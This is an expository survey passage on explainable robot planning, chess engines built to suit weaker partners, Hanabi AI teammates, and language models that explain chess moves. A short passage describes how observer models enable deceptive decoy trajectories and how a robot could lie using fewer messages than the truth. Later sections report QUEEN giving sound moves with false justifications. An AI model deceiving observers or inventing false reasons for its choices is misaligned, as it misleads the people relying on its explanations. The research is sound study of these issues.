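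A short explanation can fail when the observer learns more. If Fetch's user later hears that moving requires a crouch, but not that tucking includes one, the plan will seem impossible. Telling the user all three facts would prevent this but make the explanation longer. Several explanations may also share the same minimal length, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value them differently even though they are equivalent in theory. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a method that instead chooses the message that most reduces the difference between the user's expectations and the robot's model.

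A year after proposing the method, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested it on people in a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first experiment, participants played the robot and explained twelve routes through a damaged building by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve people only had to show that the routes were correct and the best available, and most often they marked every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked the fewest differences needed.

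Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the route with alternatives. This is a reason to doubt that corrections alone fully explain a route. A teammate who knows every blocked corridor may still have trouble seeing which of the remaining routes is shortest.

### Choosing between a message and a detour

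A robot can also combine the two approaches, changing its plan a little and explaining the rest. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati call the result a balanced plan. Their program considers pairs of a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $E$ such that the plan is the cheapest in the observer's corrected model. Among these it minimises

$$|E| + \alpha\,\bigl(C(\pi, M_R) - C^*_{M_R}\bigr),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of corrections in the explanation. The weight $\alpha$ is the number of messages that the developer would accept to avoid one unit of excess cost.

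Suppose a robot in a damaged building has to reach a room while a commander outside follows its route on an old map. The map shows an open corridor that would take 6 units of effort to use. Rubble now blocks the corridor, and clearing it would take another 10 units, for a total of 16. A detour takes 10. The commander sees only the route, so the robot wouldn't need to explain taking the corridor, but the detour would seem to take 4 units more than necessary. One message about the rubble is enough for the commander to work out that the detour takes less effort.

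| Plan | Messages | Excess cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour and explain | 1 | 0 | $1$ |
| Clear the rubble, as expected | 0 | 6 | $6\alpha$ |

The robot chooses to explain when $1 < 6\alpha$, or $\alpha > 1/6$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it takes the detour and sends the message, but with $\alpha = 0.1$, which might suit a robot with a poor radio link, it clears the rubble without sending a message.

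In the researchers' demonstration, a passage on the route the commander expected had become impassable, so even the plan closest to that expectation required one message. The robot could either send that message and clear rubble from another passage, or send three messages and take its most efficient route.

The 2018 study also measured how people reacted to the different kinds of plan. Twenty-seven participants played the commander and saw routes on twelve maps. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best or merely workable, lost 20 for a wrong answer, and lost 5 for asking to see an explanation. Most participants judged the routes correctly after seeing an explanation. The table shows the average length of the explanations and the average cost to the robot.

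| Type of plan | Messages | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

If all three plans had been available on one map with these figures, the explicable plan would have scored best for $\alpha$ below about 0.13, the balanced plan between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's lowest-cost plan above 0.5. These thresholds are only a rough guide because the averages come from different sets of maps. The explicable plans, in which the robot sends no messages, cost it almost three times as much as its lowest-cost plans, and sending a single message removed most of the difference.

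Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best on their own map. The scoring rules encouraged this, since a right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one. Asking lost them 5 points, so it was worthwhile if an explanation raised their chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. But the requests also suggest that people found it hard to check a route. The objective counts only the number of messages and the robot's costs, not this effort.

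*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats messages as actions within the plan, each with its own cost. This lets the planner use physical actions to inform the observer as well. In one example, an ordinary move costs 10. When a message costs 1, the robot sends two messages and then takes its lowest-cost route. When a message costs 100, the robot goes through a door that the commander believes is locked. Opening the door shows the commander that this belief was wrong, so the robot needs only one message, about a blocked corridor elsewhere.

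Finding such plans also takes computing time. The 2017 program for balanced plans solves a new planning problem for each possible version of the observer's model. On one simulated bartending task, it took 19 seconds when the observer's model differed from the machine's in 2 places and 93 minutes when they differed in 10. The 2019 method solved 39 of 75 test problems within half an hour each, compared with 22 for a simplified version of the 2017 program.

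### Finding out what the observer believes

All these methods depend on $M_H$, which is in the observer's head. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn $M_H$, but for their calculations they assumed that the robot already knew all of it. They also assumed that the observer could find the best plan in any model as reliably as the robot's planner could.

A mistake about $M_H$ can make a robot both less efficient and harder to understand. If the commander in the rubble example has already heard about the blocked corridor, the best route in the commander's model is the detour. A robot that assumes the commander still has the old map, and has a small $\alpha$, will clear the rubble. That plan is 6 units worse than the detour and now looks foolish to the commander.

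The experiment with HERB shows how easily this can happen. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed people would expect the robot's hand to move straight towards the object, but participants found the exaggerated movement at least as predictable. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would have to avoid the other object, another that the robot would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the bottle from above. A robot's appearance may shape such beliefs. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that the more human a household robot looked, the more often people expected it to explain itself by referring to mental capacities such as perception.

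Robots can learn models of observers from data, though not yet very precisely. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the predicted scores for how sensible a plan would look were generally between 50% and 150% of the true scores. The true scores came from a fixed rule, which is probably easier to learn than real people's judgements. *SLOT-V* (2022) learns its observer model from examples and notes that earlier planners for legible motion used models that researchers had designed by hand.

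When the robot can't tell which of several models the observer has, it can look for an explanation that works for all of them, though this explanation may include messages that a particular observer doesn't need. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes this option and also questions whether a plan must be optimal before a robot can explain it. For systems that combine separate decisions with continuous change, such as a vehicle that also has to manage its fuel, no general procedure can always find the optimal plan.

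The observer can also learn. Dragan and Srinivasa report that people became better at anticipating a robot after watching it, but improved much less when its movements were unnatural. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot give way or ask for clarification if movement alone leaves intentions unclear.

Better knowledge of the observer also makes it easier to mislead them. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) reverses the legibility score to produce paths that head for a decoy before turning towards the real goal. It also covers planning for several observers. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that the mental models used for explanation can also be used for deception. Model reconciliation prevents this by requiring every correction to agree with the robot's own model. Without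 that rule, the robot could score better on the objective by telling a lie that took fewer messages than the truth.

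## Strong play that a weaker partner can continue

In most of the robot studies, people watched a machine and rated it or guessed its goal. When a partner has to act next, researchers can instead measure how well the partner does. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) calls a strong player skill-compatible if a much weaker one can take over at any moment and still perform well. The players exchange no words, so the test covers whether the strong player's actions are comprehensible but not whether it can explain them.

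Hamade and colleagues also propose calling a strong player's action interpretable if and only if a weaker player can find an effective follow-up. This definition suits chess, where a good move may have no short explanation. But it requires less than ordinary understanding, since a player can continue well from a simple position without knowing why the last move was good.

### Evaluations that assume the best moves

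Chess players often copy an engine's move and then find that they can't follow it up. An engine evaluation assumes that both sides will keep finding the best moves, and Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard these are for people to find. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in centipawns between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. Barthelemy assumes that a player chooses between these two and picks the best with probability

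$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. Multiplying the probabilities along a line gives the chance of finding all of it, including the opponent's replies. The line's entropy is $S = -\log_2 \prod_i p_i$, so each extra bit halves that chance.

If the gap is 50 centipawns at each of eight half-moves, four by each side, a beginner has a 62% chance of finding each move and a 2.3% chance of finding the whole line. An expert's chances are 99.3% and 95%.

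Barthelemy applied the formula to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners, the average entropy over eight half-moves was between 6 and 7 bits, and a player has a 1 in 64 chance of finding a 6-bit line. About 64% of the positions were within one pawn of equality. Near equality, even the model's experts often faced lines that were hard to find. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people.

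The values of $\Delta_0$ are rough estimates from earlier research, and Barthelemy did not test whether players could find the lines. The measure also exaggerates the difficulty, because entropy is highest when the two best moves are equally good, and a player who plays the other one instead of the engine's choice loses nothing. To measure how much a weaker player loses by taking over, researchers have to let one play on.

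### Two chess tests with a weak partner

Hamade and colleagues did this with engines in both roles. Their standard strong engine, rated about 3050, was a small version of Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. The weak partner was Maia 1100, a network that imitates Lichess players rated about 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the site.

In both tests, two teams play each other, each made up of a strong engine and a weak one. In the tag-team test, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", a popular chess variant, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often makes inferior choices because they suit his partner better.

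The researchers built three kinds of compatible engine:

- The tree engine searches ahead using only Maia's move predictions and evaluations, so it concentrates on continuations that a weak player is likely to choose.
- The expector engine simulates the other players and picks the move with the best average result over a short horizon.
- The attuned engine starts as Leela. The researchers generated 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia, then adjusted Leela's network to predict the moves and results in them.

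For the tag-team test, the expector looks two half-moves ahead. Either opponent may make the next move, and either partner the one after, which gives four equally likely cases $s$. If $w(m,s)$ is the winning chance after move $m$ in case $s$, the engine chooses

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_s w(m,s).$$

Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning if the strong partner moves next but 40% if the weak partner does, while another gives 75% and 70%. A standard engine chooses the first move, but the expector chooses the second because its average chance of winning is higher (72.5% versus 65%). In hand and brain, the expector averages over the moves that Maia is likely to make with each type of piece.

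The table shows the percentage of points each engine scored against Leela, counting each draw as half a point. In the team tests, both sides had Maia 1100 as the weak partner.

| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 or 4.5 |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

The attuned engine has two solo scores because the researchers trained a separate version for each test. The expector has only one, for its tag-team version, because its other version names only pieces.

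All three compatible engines beat Leela in both team tests but lost heavily to it when they played without partners. By the Elo formula, the expector was about 315 points weaker than Leela when each played alone, but its tag team was about 120 points stronger than Leela's. Maia did poorly as the strong partner, so a weak player doesn't simply do best with a similar partner.

The researchers also measured how much each move reduced a team's winning chance. In the expector's tag-team games, the expector lost 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela lost 1.16. The expector's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move and Leela's weak partner lost 4.21. The expector therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela, but its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's partner, a difference four times as large.

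### How much solo strength the engines had to give up

Hamade and colleagues trained a variant of the attuned engine on Leela's moves but not on Maia's. Its solo score against Leela rose to 36.5%, but its tag-team score fell to 52%. They suspect that learning Maia's moves helps the engine search the continuations its partner will choose.

The expector, however, scored at least as well as the tree and attuned engines when playing alone, and much better in the tag team. Neither of those two engines therefore offers the best available trade-off between solo strength and compatibility on that test, and most of their loss in solo strength was not necessary for compatibility.

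Even the expector's solo score may overstate how much playing strength a program must give up to suit a weaker partner. To save computing time, the expector compared only five candidate moves and evaluated them with a much shallower search than Leela's. It also needed models of the other three players. A program that knows whether it has a partner could use Leela's moves when playing alone and the expector's in a team.

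### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

Each strong engine had a weak partner and also faced a weak opponent, so it could win by leaving its partner easy positions or by setting traps for the other team's Maia. The team scores therefore measure more than how well the weak partner could follow the strong one.

Hamade and colleagues separated these effects with two modified expectors. One accounted only for who would make the opponent's next move, so it could set traps but not prepare positions for its partner. It scored 62.5% in the tag team. The other, which scored 57.0%, treated Leela as always making the opponent's next move, so it gained nothing by setting traps for Maia. Helping a partner was therefore enough to beat Leela, though tricking the opponent worked better.

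The tree and attuned engines also improved their partner's play over the longer term. Their partner did better than Leela's even when neither strong engine had made either of the previous two half-moves. The tree and attuned engines had apparently steered the game towards positions that suited their partner.

In hand and brain, the tree engine had the best score even though its choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than Maia's own choices would have. When it overruled its partner's preferred piece, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 3.8 when Leela overruled its own partner. The researchers describe all three engines as playing "more intelligibly to weaker partners", but a good part of the engines' success came from being hard to play against.

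### Engines that predict human moves

Maia also represents another approach to comprehensible play, which is to make the moves that people make. Its training objective is to predict a person's move $m$ from the position $x$. Later versions also use the ratings of the player, $r$, and the opponent, $r'$. Training increases the average log-probability of the moves that people really played:

$$J_{\text{imitate}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p_\theta(m \mid x, r, r')].$$

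The original Maia of 2020 used a separate network for each rating band, so its predictions could jump from a good move to a blunder and back as the rating rose. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced these with one network for all levels. The predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a random sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original.

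Tang and colleagues also measured how often engines that play to win choose the same move as a person. For the weakest of three skill groups, Leela matched 40.5% of moves at its best setting, and Maia-2, which models human play, matched 51.7%. For the strongest group, the figures were 48.7% and 53.9%. Strong players' moves are therefore closer to Leela's, but Maia-2 still predicts them better.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared the main predictors of human moves on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The original Maia matched 51.6% of moves and Maia-2 matched 52.0%. Allie, which treats a game as a text of moves, reached 55.9% with search. The paper's own model, Maia-3, reached 57.1%, and *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves. Unlike Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 use earlier moves as well as the current position, which helps because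 people follow plans.

No model could match close to 100% of human moves. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur may choose different moves in the same position. If half the players at some level would capture a pawn and half would defend one, even a perfect model's top choice would match only half of them. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move-matching accuracy for ignoring this variety. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a second measure, the probability that a model gave to the move the person played.

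Imitating people differs from playing to win, because a good imitation includes their mistakes, and from explaining, because Maia outputs likely moves without reasons. An imitated move, like an explicable plan, is close to what an observer expects, but even a blunder that everyone expects can leave a partner in trouble. A compatible move, by contrast, may be surprising as long as the partner can continue from it. Imitation is still useful for building compatible engines, since the tree and expector engines use Maia to predict their partner's moves.

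Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and task performance "need not be opposing goals". They used the same network design for Maia-3, which they trained on human games, and for a new version of Leela, which they trained on games between engines. The new Leela was over 100 Elo points stronger than a version with an older design. These results show that one design can serve both goals, but not that a single trained network can play both like a person and at top strength.

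### Partners that people like

Hamade and colleagues did not test their engines with human partners. Researchers have tested AI with human partners in Hanabi, a card game in which two or more players work together to build five stacks of cards for up to 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number.

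Programs that learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves tend to invent private codes, such as using a hint about a colour to mean "discard your fifth card". According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learned players from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. A program trained with Other-Play, a later method meant to prevent such codes, averaged 22.5 points with unfamiliar programs but 15.8 with people in an earlier small test. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 points for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

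*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the Other-Play program with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. Twenty-nine people each played three games with each program without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, although a sample this small could have missed a modest difference. But the participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and said they understood it better.

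One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet gave SmartBot the highest possible preference rating. Experienced players rated Other-Play lower than novices did, perhaps because its unfamiliar conventions made their knowledge of the game less useful. After the AI ignored several hints, one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

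A larger study found that people don't dislike learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight programs. Participants gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to programs trained by off-belief learning, which starts from a player that relies only on what the cards and hints literally reveal. One of these programs was also the strongest when paired with a copy of itself, with an average score of 24.2.

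The team's score poorly predicted people's ratings of a program. Without a program that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Programs that more often discarded a card they had enough information to identify as playable got lower ratings. The researchers suggest training programs to avoid moves that merely look irrational, or explaining such moves beforehand. Avoiding them could lower the score if some are good, like move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which observers at first took for a mistake.

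### Whether the most accurate adviser is the best teammate

Many systems only advise a person, who makes the final decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one $-\beta$, and solving the case takes effort worth $\lambda$. If the person is right with probability $a$ when working alone, accepting is worthwhile when the system's confidence is at least

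$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

With $a = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 75%. Suppose one system is 74% confident and 74% accurate on every case, so the person never accepts its advice and earns 0.5 per case. Another system is certain and correct on 40% of cases and 50% accurate on the rest. It is only 70% accurate overall, but the person can accept its certain answers and earns $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ per case. The less accurate system is the better teammate because the person knows when to rely on it.

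The experiments support this less clearly than the example does. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model on six datasets, first for accuracy and then for the team's expected utility, in which a correct recommendation counts for more when the system is more confident in it. Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 cases, usually with some loss of accuracy. But the average reward from the actual decisions fell in 9 of the 12, including all eight that used real data.

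Retraining a simple model that predicted deaths in hospital lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 87.7% and raised expected utility from 0.694 to 0.760, but the actual reward fell from 0.800 to 0.765. On loan data, the retrained model became uncertain about every case, so the simulated user had to handle them all and earned 0.500, compared with 0.575 with the accurate model. An exhaustive search over simpler models found some that earned more actual reward than the accurate ones, so part of the difficulty was choosing a good training objective. The experiments involved no people, and the simulated user always trusted the system's stated confidence.

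### The team's result as the objective

Compatibility with a weaker partner can lower or raise an engine's score, depending on the task. Playing alone against Leela, the expector scores 14%, compared with 50% for Leela against itself. In the tag-team test, using Leela instead of the expector lowers the score by 16.5 percentage points. If the goal is to win the tag-team test, the outcome reward already accounts for the partner's needs, so the developer doesn't need a separate term for the listener.

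Rewarding the team's result still doesn't guarantee comprehensible play. Hanabi programs with private codes also maximise a team score, but they train with copies that share the code. The training partner has to resemble the eventual partner in more than skill. When Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as Maia 1100, the expector designed for Maia scored only 44% with it in the tag team. With models of 23 individual Lichess players, an expector that used the nearest general Maia had a median score of 53.3%, compared with 66.5% when it knew its partner exactly.

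Better models of individuals could recover some of this. *Matilda* reports that adapting Maia to one person improves its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but requires at least 5,000 of that person's games, while a newer method can start from about 20 games.

The team tests also require the weak partner to take part. Even with the expector's help, Maia lost more than twice as much winning chance per move as either strong engine, so a developer who cared only about winning would let Leela make every move. Compatibility matters when a person takes part for a reason other than winning. Bansal and colleagues give the example of laws that forbid full automation of some decisions, and many people want to play the game themselves.

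## Putting a chess engine's knowledge into words

The engines that Hamade and colleagues built for team chess helped a weaker partner through their moves alone. A chess student usually also wants a reason for a move, preferably one that will be useful in other positions. Researchers have therefore tried to connect engines, which can judge positions well enough to find such a reason, with language models, which can put it into words.

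### Early commentary programs

The first commentary programs filled in sentence templates. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) describes these as precise but limited in variety. For *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (2018), Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues instead collected more than 298,000 moves with human comments from about 11,000 games on a social forum and trained a neural network to write similar comments. A network trained this way can learn how forum members talk about chess, but it also learns their mistakes.

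Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, used the chess engine Leela to judge moves and a language model to comment on them. They first tagged each human comment with what it said, such as "blunder" or the better move it suggested. They then trained the language model to write a comment from the game so far, the move and the tags. For a new game, the tags came from Leela. If Leela's estimate of the winning chance fell sharply after a move, for example, the program gave the language model the tag "blunder", and the model wrote a comment to match.

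Human judges preferred these comments to those of Jhamtani and colleagues' system at least 72% of the time. But they preferred the tagged model's comments to those of the same type of language model, given the full position and no tags, only 54% to 59% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from a better language model and not from the engine.

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2025) built a system that, as Press and Golubev describe it, checks the Leela engine's internal calculations for 21 chess concepts and gives a language model the five most relevant. All of these programs comment on moves they did not choose. More recent systems also choose the move, so their playing strength and explanations can be compared.

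### How QUEEN learned to play and explain

In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues introduced QUEEN, which writes an analysis of a position, recommends a move and predicts the moves that will follow. It has about four billion parameters and combines two existing networks: a version of Leela that plays at near-superhuman strength without searching, and SmolLM3, a small language model with little or no special training in chess.

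Leela's network represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, and revises them in 15 steps called layers. SmolLM3 does the same for text, with one list for each word or part of a word. QUEEN connects the two through cross-attention, which lets the language model draw on the engine's lists whenever it writes a word. Let $d$ be the language model's current list and $e_s$ the engine's list for square $s$. The connection changes $d$ to

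$$d + \tanh(\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{64} w_s\, v(e_s),$$

where $v(e_s)$ is the information taken from square $s$ and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. The weights depend on $d$, so the model can draw mainly on the king's square when it writes about the king and on other squares later. Training begins with $\alpha = 0$, which switches the connection off, and adjusts $\alpha$ along with the other parameters of the connection. There are 16 such connections, so the language model has access to both early and late stages of the engine's calculation.

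At first the language model can't interpret the engine's numbers. Bhaskar and colleagues taught it to do so with questions that a program could generate and check. They kept both original networks fixed and trained only the connections and some new symbols for squares and pieces. The questions came in four stages:

| Subject | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the board now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
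| Moves available now | Which pieces can check the Black king? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after a given series of moves | Which pieces are on the fourth rank after the bishop moves to h4? | 99.97% |
| Moves available after a given series of moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after the pawn moves to e4? | 96.07% |

The researchers then trained the model on full explanations. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6-Sol wrote analyses of 15,000 positions, and the researchers kept the 8,602 that did not recommend an illegal or clearly bad move. After this training, the model had a rating of 1782.

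The model needed both the engine and the questions at this stage. It chose an acceptable first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. The figure fell to 9.7% for a version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's numbers, although the list described the position completely, and to 1.3% for a version with Leela but without the questions.

The rest of the training resembles AlphaZero's, except that the improved judgement the network learns to reproduce is a written explanation. One round works as follows:

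1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If all three are poor, the program replaces the worst with Stockfish's choice.
2. The model analyses the position after each of the three moves, from the opponent's side.
3. If one of these analyses contains a serious mistake, the program starts again from that later position. It continues until it finds a position whose three follow-up analyses are sound.
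4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the starting position, under instructions not to add any ideas of its own.
5. The program compares the expected line in the merged explanation with the one in the original. At the first move where they differ, it asks Stockfish which is better, and it keeps the merged explanation only if that one has the better move.
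6. The model trains on the explanations that remain, usually about 250,000 of them.

The choice among the three moves follows the rule that engines use when they work back from later positions. If $V(p)$ is the value of position $p$ for the player to move, and $p_m$ is the position after move $m$, then

$$V(p) = \max_m\, [-V(p_m)].$$

If the three moves would leave the opponent at +0.5, −0.2 and −1.1 pawns respectively, the last move is best and the position is worth +1.1 to the player. Bhaskar and colleagues call their procedure a natural-language version of this rule, because the merged text also includes the reasons the chosen move is best and the problems with the others. After enough rounds, the model can write such a comparison without analysing the later positions separately.

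### QUEEN's strength and the quality of its text

Over seven rounds QUEEN's rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Each rating comes from only 32 games against engines of known strength, so by the Elo formula the standard error is up to about 80 points near the top of this range. The drop from 2539 to 2434 may therefore be chance, and QUEEN's final rating is too close to that of the median grandmaster on Lichess, 2730, to tell which is stronger. QUEEN is clearly stronger than the general-purpose language models.

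A language model also scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on structural coherence (the moves and lines discussed), conceptual coherence (ideas such as forks and pins), and fluency of the English.

| Model | Elo | Structural | Conceptual | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
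| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |

QUEEN is the strongest player in the table but has the lowest score for conceptual coherence. Even Luna, which is almost 900 points weaker, scored higher. On the judge's scale, 2 means that most of the chess concepts in a text are wrong, and 3 means that the text is generally correct but has serious errors about patterns. Bhaskar and colleagues describe QUEEN's coherence as close to Sol's, which is true of the lines QUEEN discusses but not of the ideas it uses to describe them.

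For example, one of QUEEN's sample explanations recommends moving the queen to c2 and gives a plausible plan of bringing a rook to d1 and then advancing the e-pawn. But it also states that a Black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square". Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so it has already moved at least twice. An experienced player would ignore the error, but it might confuse a beginner.

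The judge was GPT-5.6-Sol, so it rated both its own explanations and those of a model trained on its writing. A preference for its own style could have raised both scores. The judge had Stockfish's three best lines for each position, which should have helped it check the moves more than the concepts. No people rated the explanations, so the gap between 2.76 and 3.61 comes from one model's ratings.

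Bhaskar and colleagues measured playing strength after every round but scored conceptual coherence only for the final model, so it is unknown how coherence changed while the rating rose by 915 points. The results show that a strong player can write poor explanations, but not that becoming stronger made the explanations worse.

The training method gives a reason to expect good moves with false explanations, because the program keeps or discards an explanation based on its moves and never checks whether a supposed fork attacks two pieces. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that such false claims pass from the separate analyses into the merged one, and from there into the next model. Like an outcome reward, the filter accepts a good move with a false reason as readily as one with a true reason.

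A variant of QUEEN learned its first explanations from templates based on Stockfish's older, handwritten scoring rules, without any text from Sol. It started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the standard version at the same point. The researchers take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't need a leading language model to learn to explain well. But they compared the two versions only on playing strength, which doesn't show how well either one explains.

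QUEEN's expected lines are also less reliable than its moves. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but its whole line did so only 66.6% of the time. So in about three positions out of ten, QUEEN recommended an acceptable move but supported it with a faulty line. Gemini's figures were 89.0% for first moves and 63.0% for whole lines. Longer lines have more chances for error, so comparing the models would be fairer if all the lines were the same length.

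It is also unclear whether the written reasons influence the move. QUEEN might simply copy Leela's preferred move and make up a justification. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues chose 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN picked Leela's first choice in 46.2% of them, so it doesn't just copy that choice. But a model can depart from Leela without using its written reasons, so the test doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

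QUEEN remains weaker than the Leela network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of expressing the engine's knowledge in language and call it a form of verbalization debt. Part of the gap may have other causes, such as the language model's small size. To measure how much explaining weakens QUEEN's play, the researchers would need to train the same combined network to output only moves and compare its rating with QUEEN's.

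### Verbalization debt

Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* and measured the debt more directly. They trained two versions of a language model that can consult Leela while it works on a chess task. In both versions, Leela's answer includes a short text that lists its preferred moves, with probabilities and evaluations. One version, LLAMIA, also receives 32 latent tokens, while the other, LLAMIA-Verb, receives only the text.

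A latent token is a list of numbers like the one that a language model uses for a word, except that it doesn't stand for any word. LLAMIA's tokens come from the second-last layer of Leela's network, through a small translating network that trains together with the language model. If $S$ is the score on a task, the verbalization debt is

$$D = S(\text{text and latent tokens}) - S(\text{text only}).$$

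The two versions used the same engine, 14-billion-parameter language model and rewards. The table also includes a third model that trained on the tasks without an engine.

| Task | No engine | Text only | Text and latent tokens | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict human moves | 34% | 45% | 53% | 8 points |
| Predict human moves in unusual games | 19% | 39% | 49% | 10 points |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
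| Rank puzzles by interest | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Explain a move | 16.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 12.6 |
| Comment on a game | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The unusual games include those of top grandmasters and games played with little time left. The puzzle scores are correlations with rankings from Lichess users. The score for explaining a move reflects how many words and word pairs the text shares with a human comment. For game commentary, another language model, GPT-4o, rates the text from 0 to 1. Elsewhere, the paper reports different LLAMIA scores for three of the tasks: 57% for unusual games, 0.67 for difficulty and 50.3 for explaining a move. LLAMIA clearly beats the text-only version with either set of scores.

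The tasks use different scales, so the contribution of the engine's text is easier to compare as a share of the total gain from the engine. In predicting ordinary human moves, the text alone raised the score by 11 of the 19 points that LLAMIA gained, or 58%. The share was 44% for game commentary and 2% for puzzle interest. This makes sense, because a list of good moves is a fair guide to what people will play but a poor guide to whether they will enjoy a puzzle.

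Two further experiments support the view that the tokens carry information about the position. A version that received latent tokens without any text did almost as well as LLAMIA on every task, scoring 0.73 for game commentary. When Harini S I and colleagues swapped 8 of the 32 tokens for tokens from other positions, the score for commentary fell from 0.75 to 0.63 and the correlation for puzzle interest fell from 0.52 to 0.38. If the model had benefited only from having more numbers to work with, the swap should have made little difference.

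The versions also used the engine differently. LLAMIA-Verb adopted Leela's top recommendation in 62% to 76% of cases, whatever the task. When LLAMIA commented on games, its most common strategy was to try another move, consult Leela about the resulting position and compare the two moves. Human annotators do something similar when they explain why one move was better than another.

Harini S I and colleagues conclude that putting an engine's knowledge into words is a structural bottleneck, because the debt persisted in language models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they tested only one kind of summary. A longer text could include more of what Leela calculates, such as the probability of every legal move. A more capable language model can also get more out of the same kind of text. GPT-5.1, which received Leela's output as text and had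 no special training, scored 0.55 for game commentary, compared with 0.40 for LLAMIA-Verb and 0.75 for LLAMIA.

The debt measures how much worse a language model performs when it receives the engine's knowledge as text rather than as latent tokens, which people can't read. It doesn't measure what is lost between the explanation and its reader, because both versions give their final answer in ordinary words. LLAMIA's results show that a program can write good commentary if it has more than a summary to work from.

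### Players' judgements of the commentary

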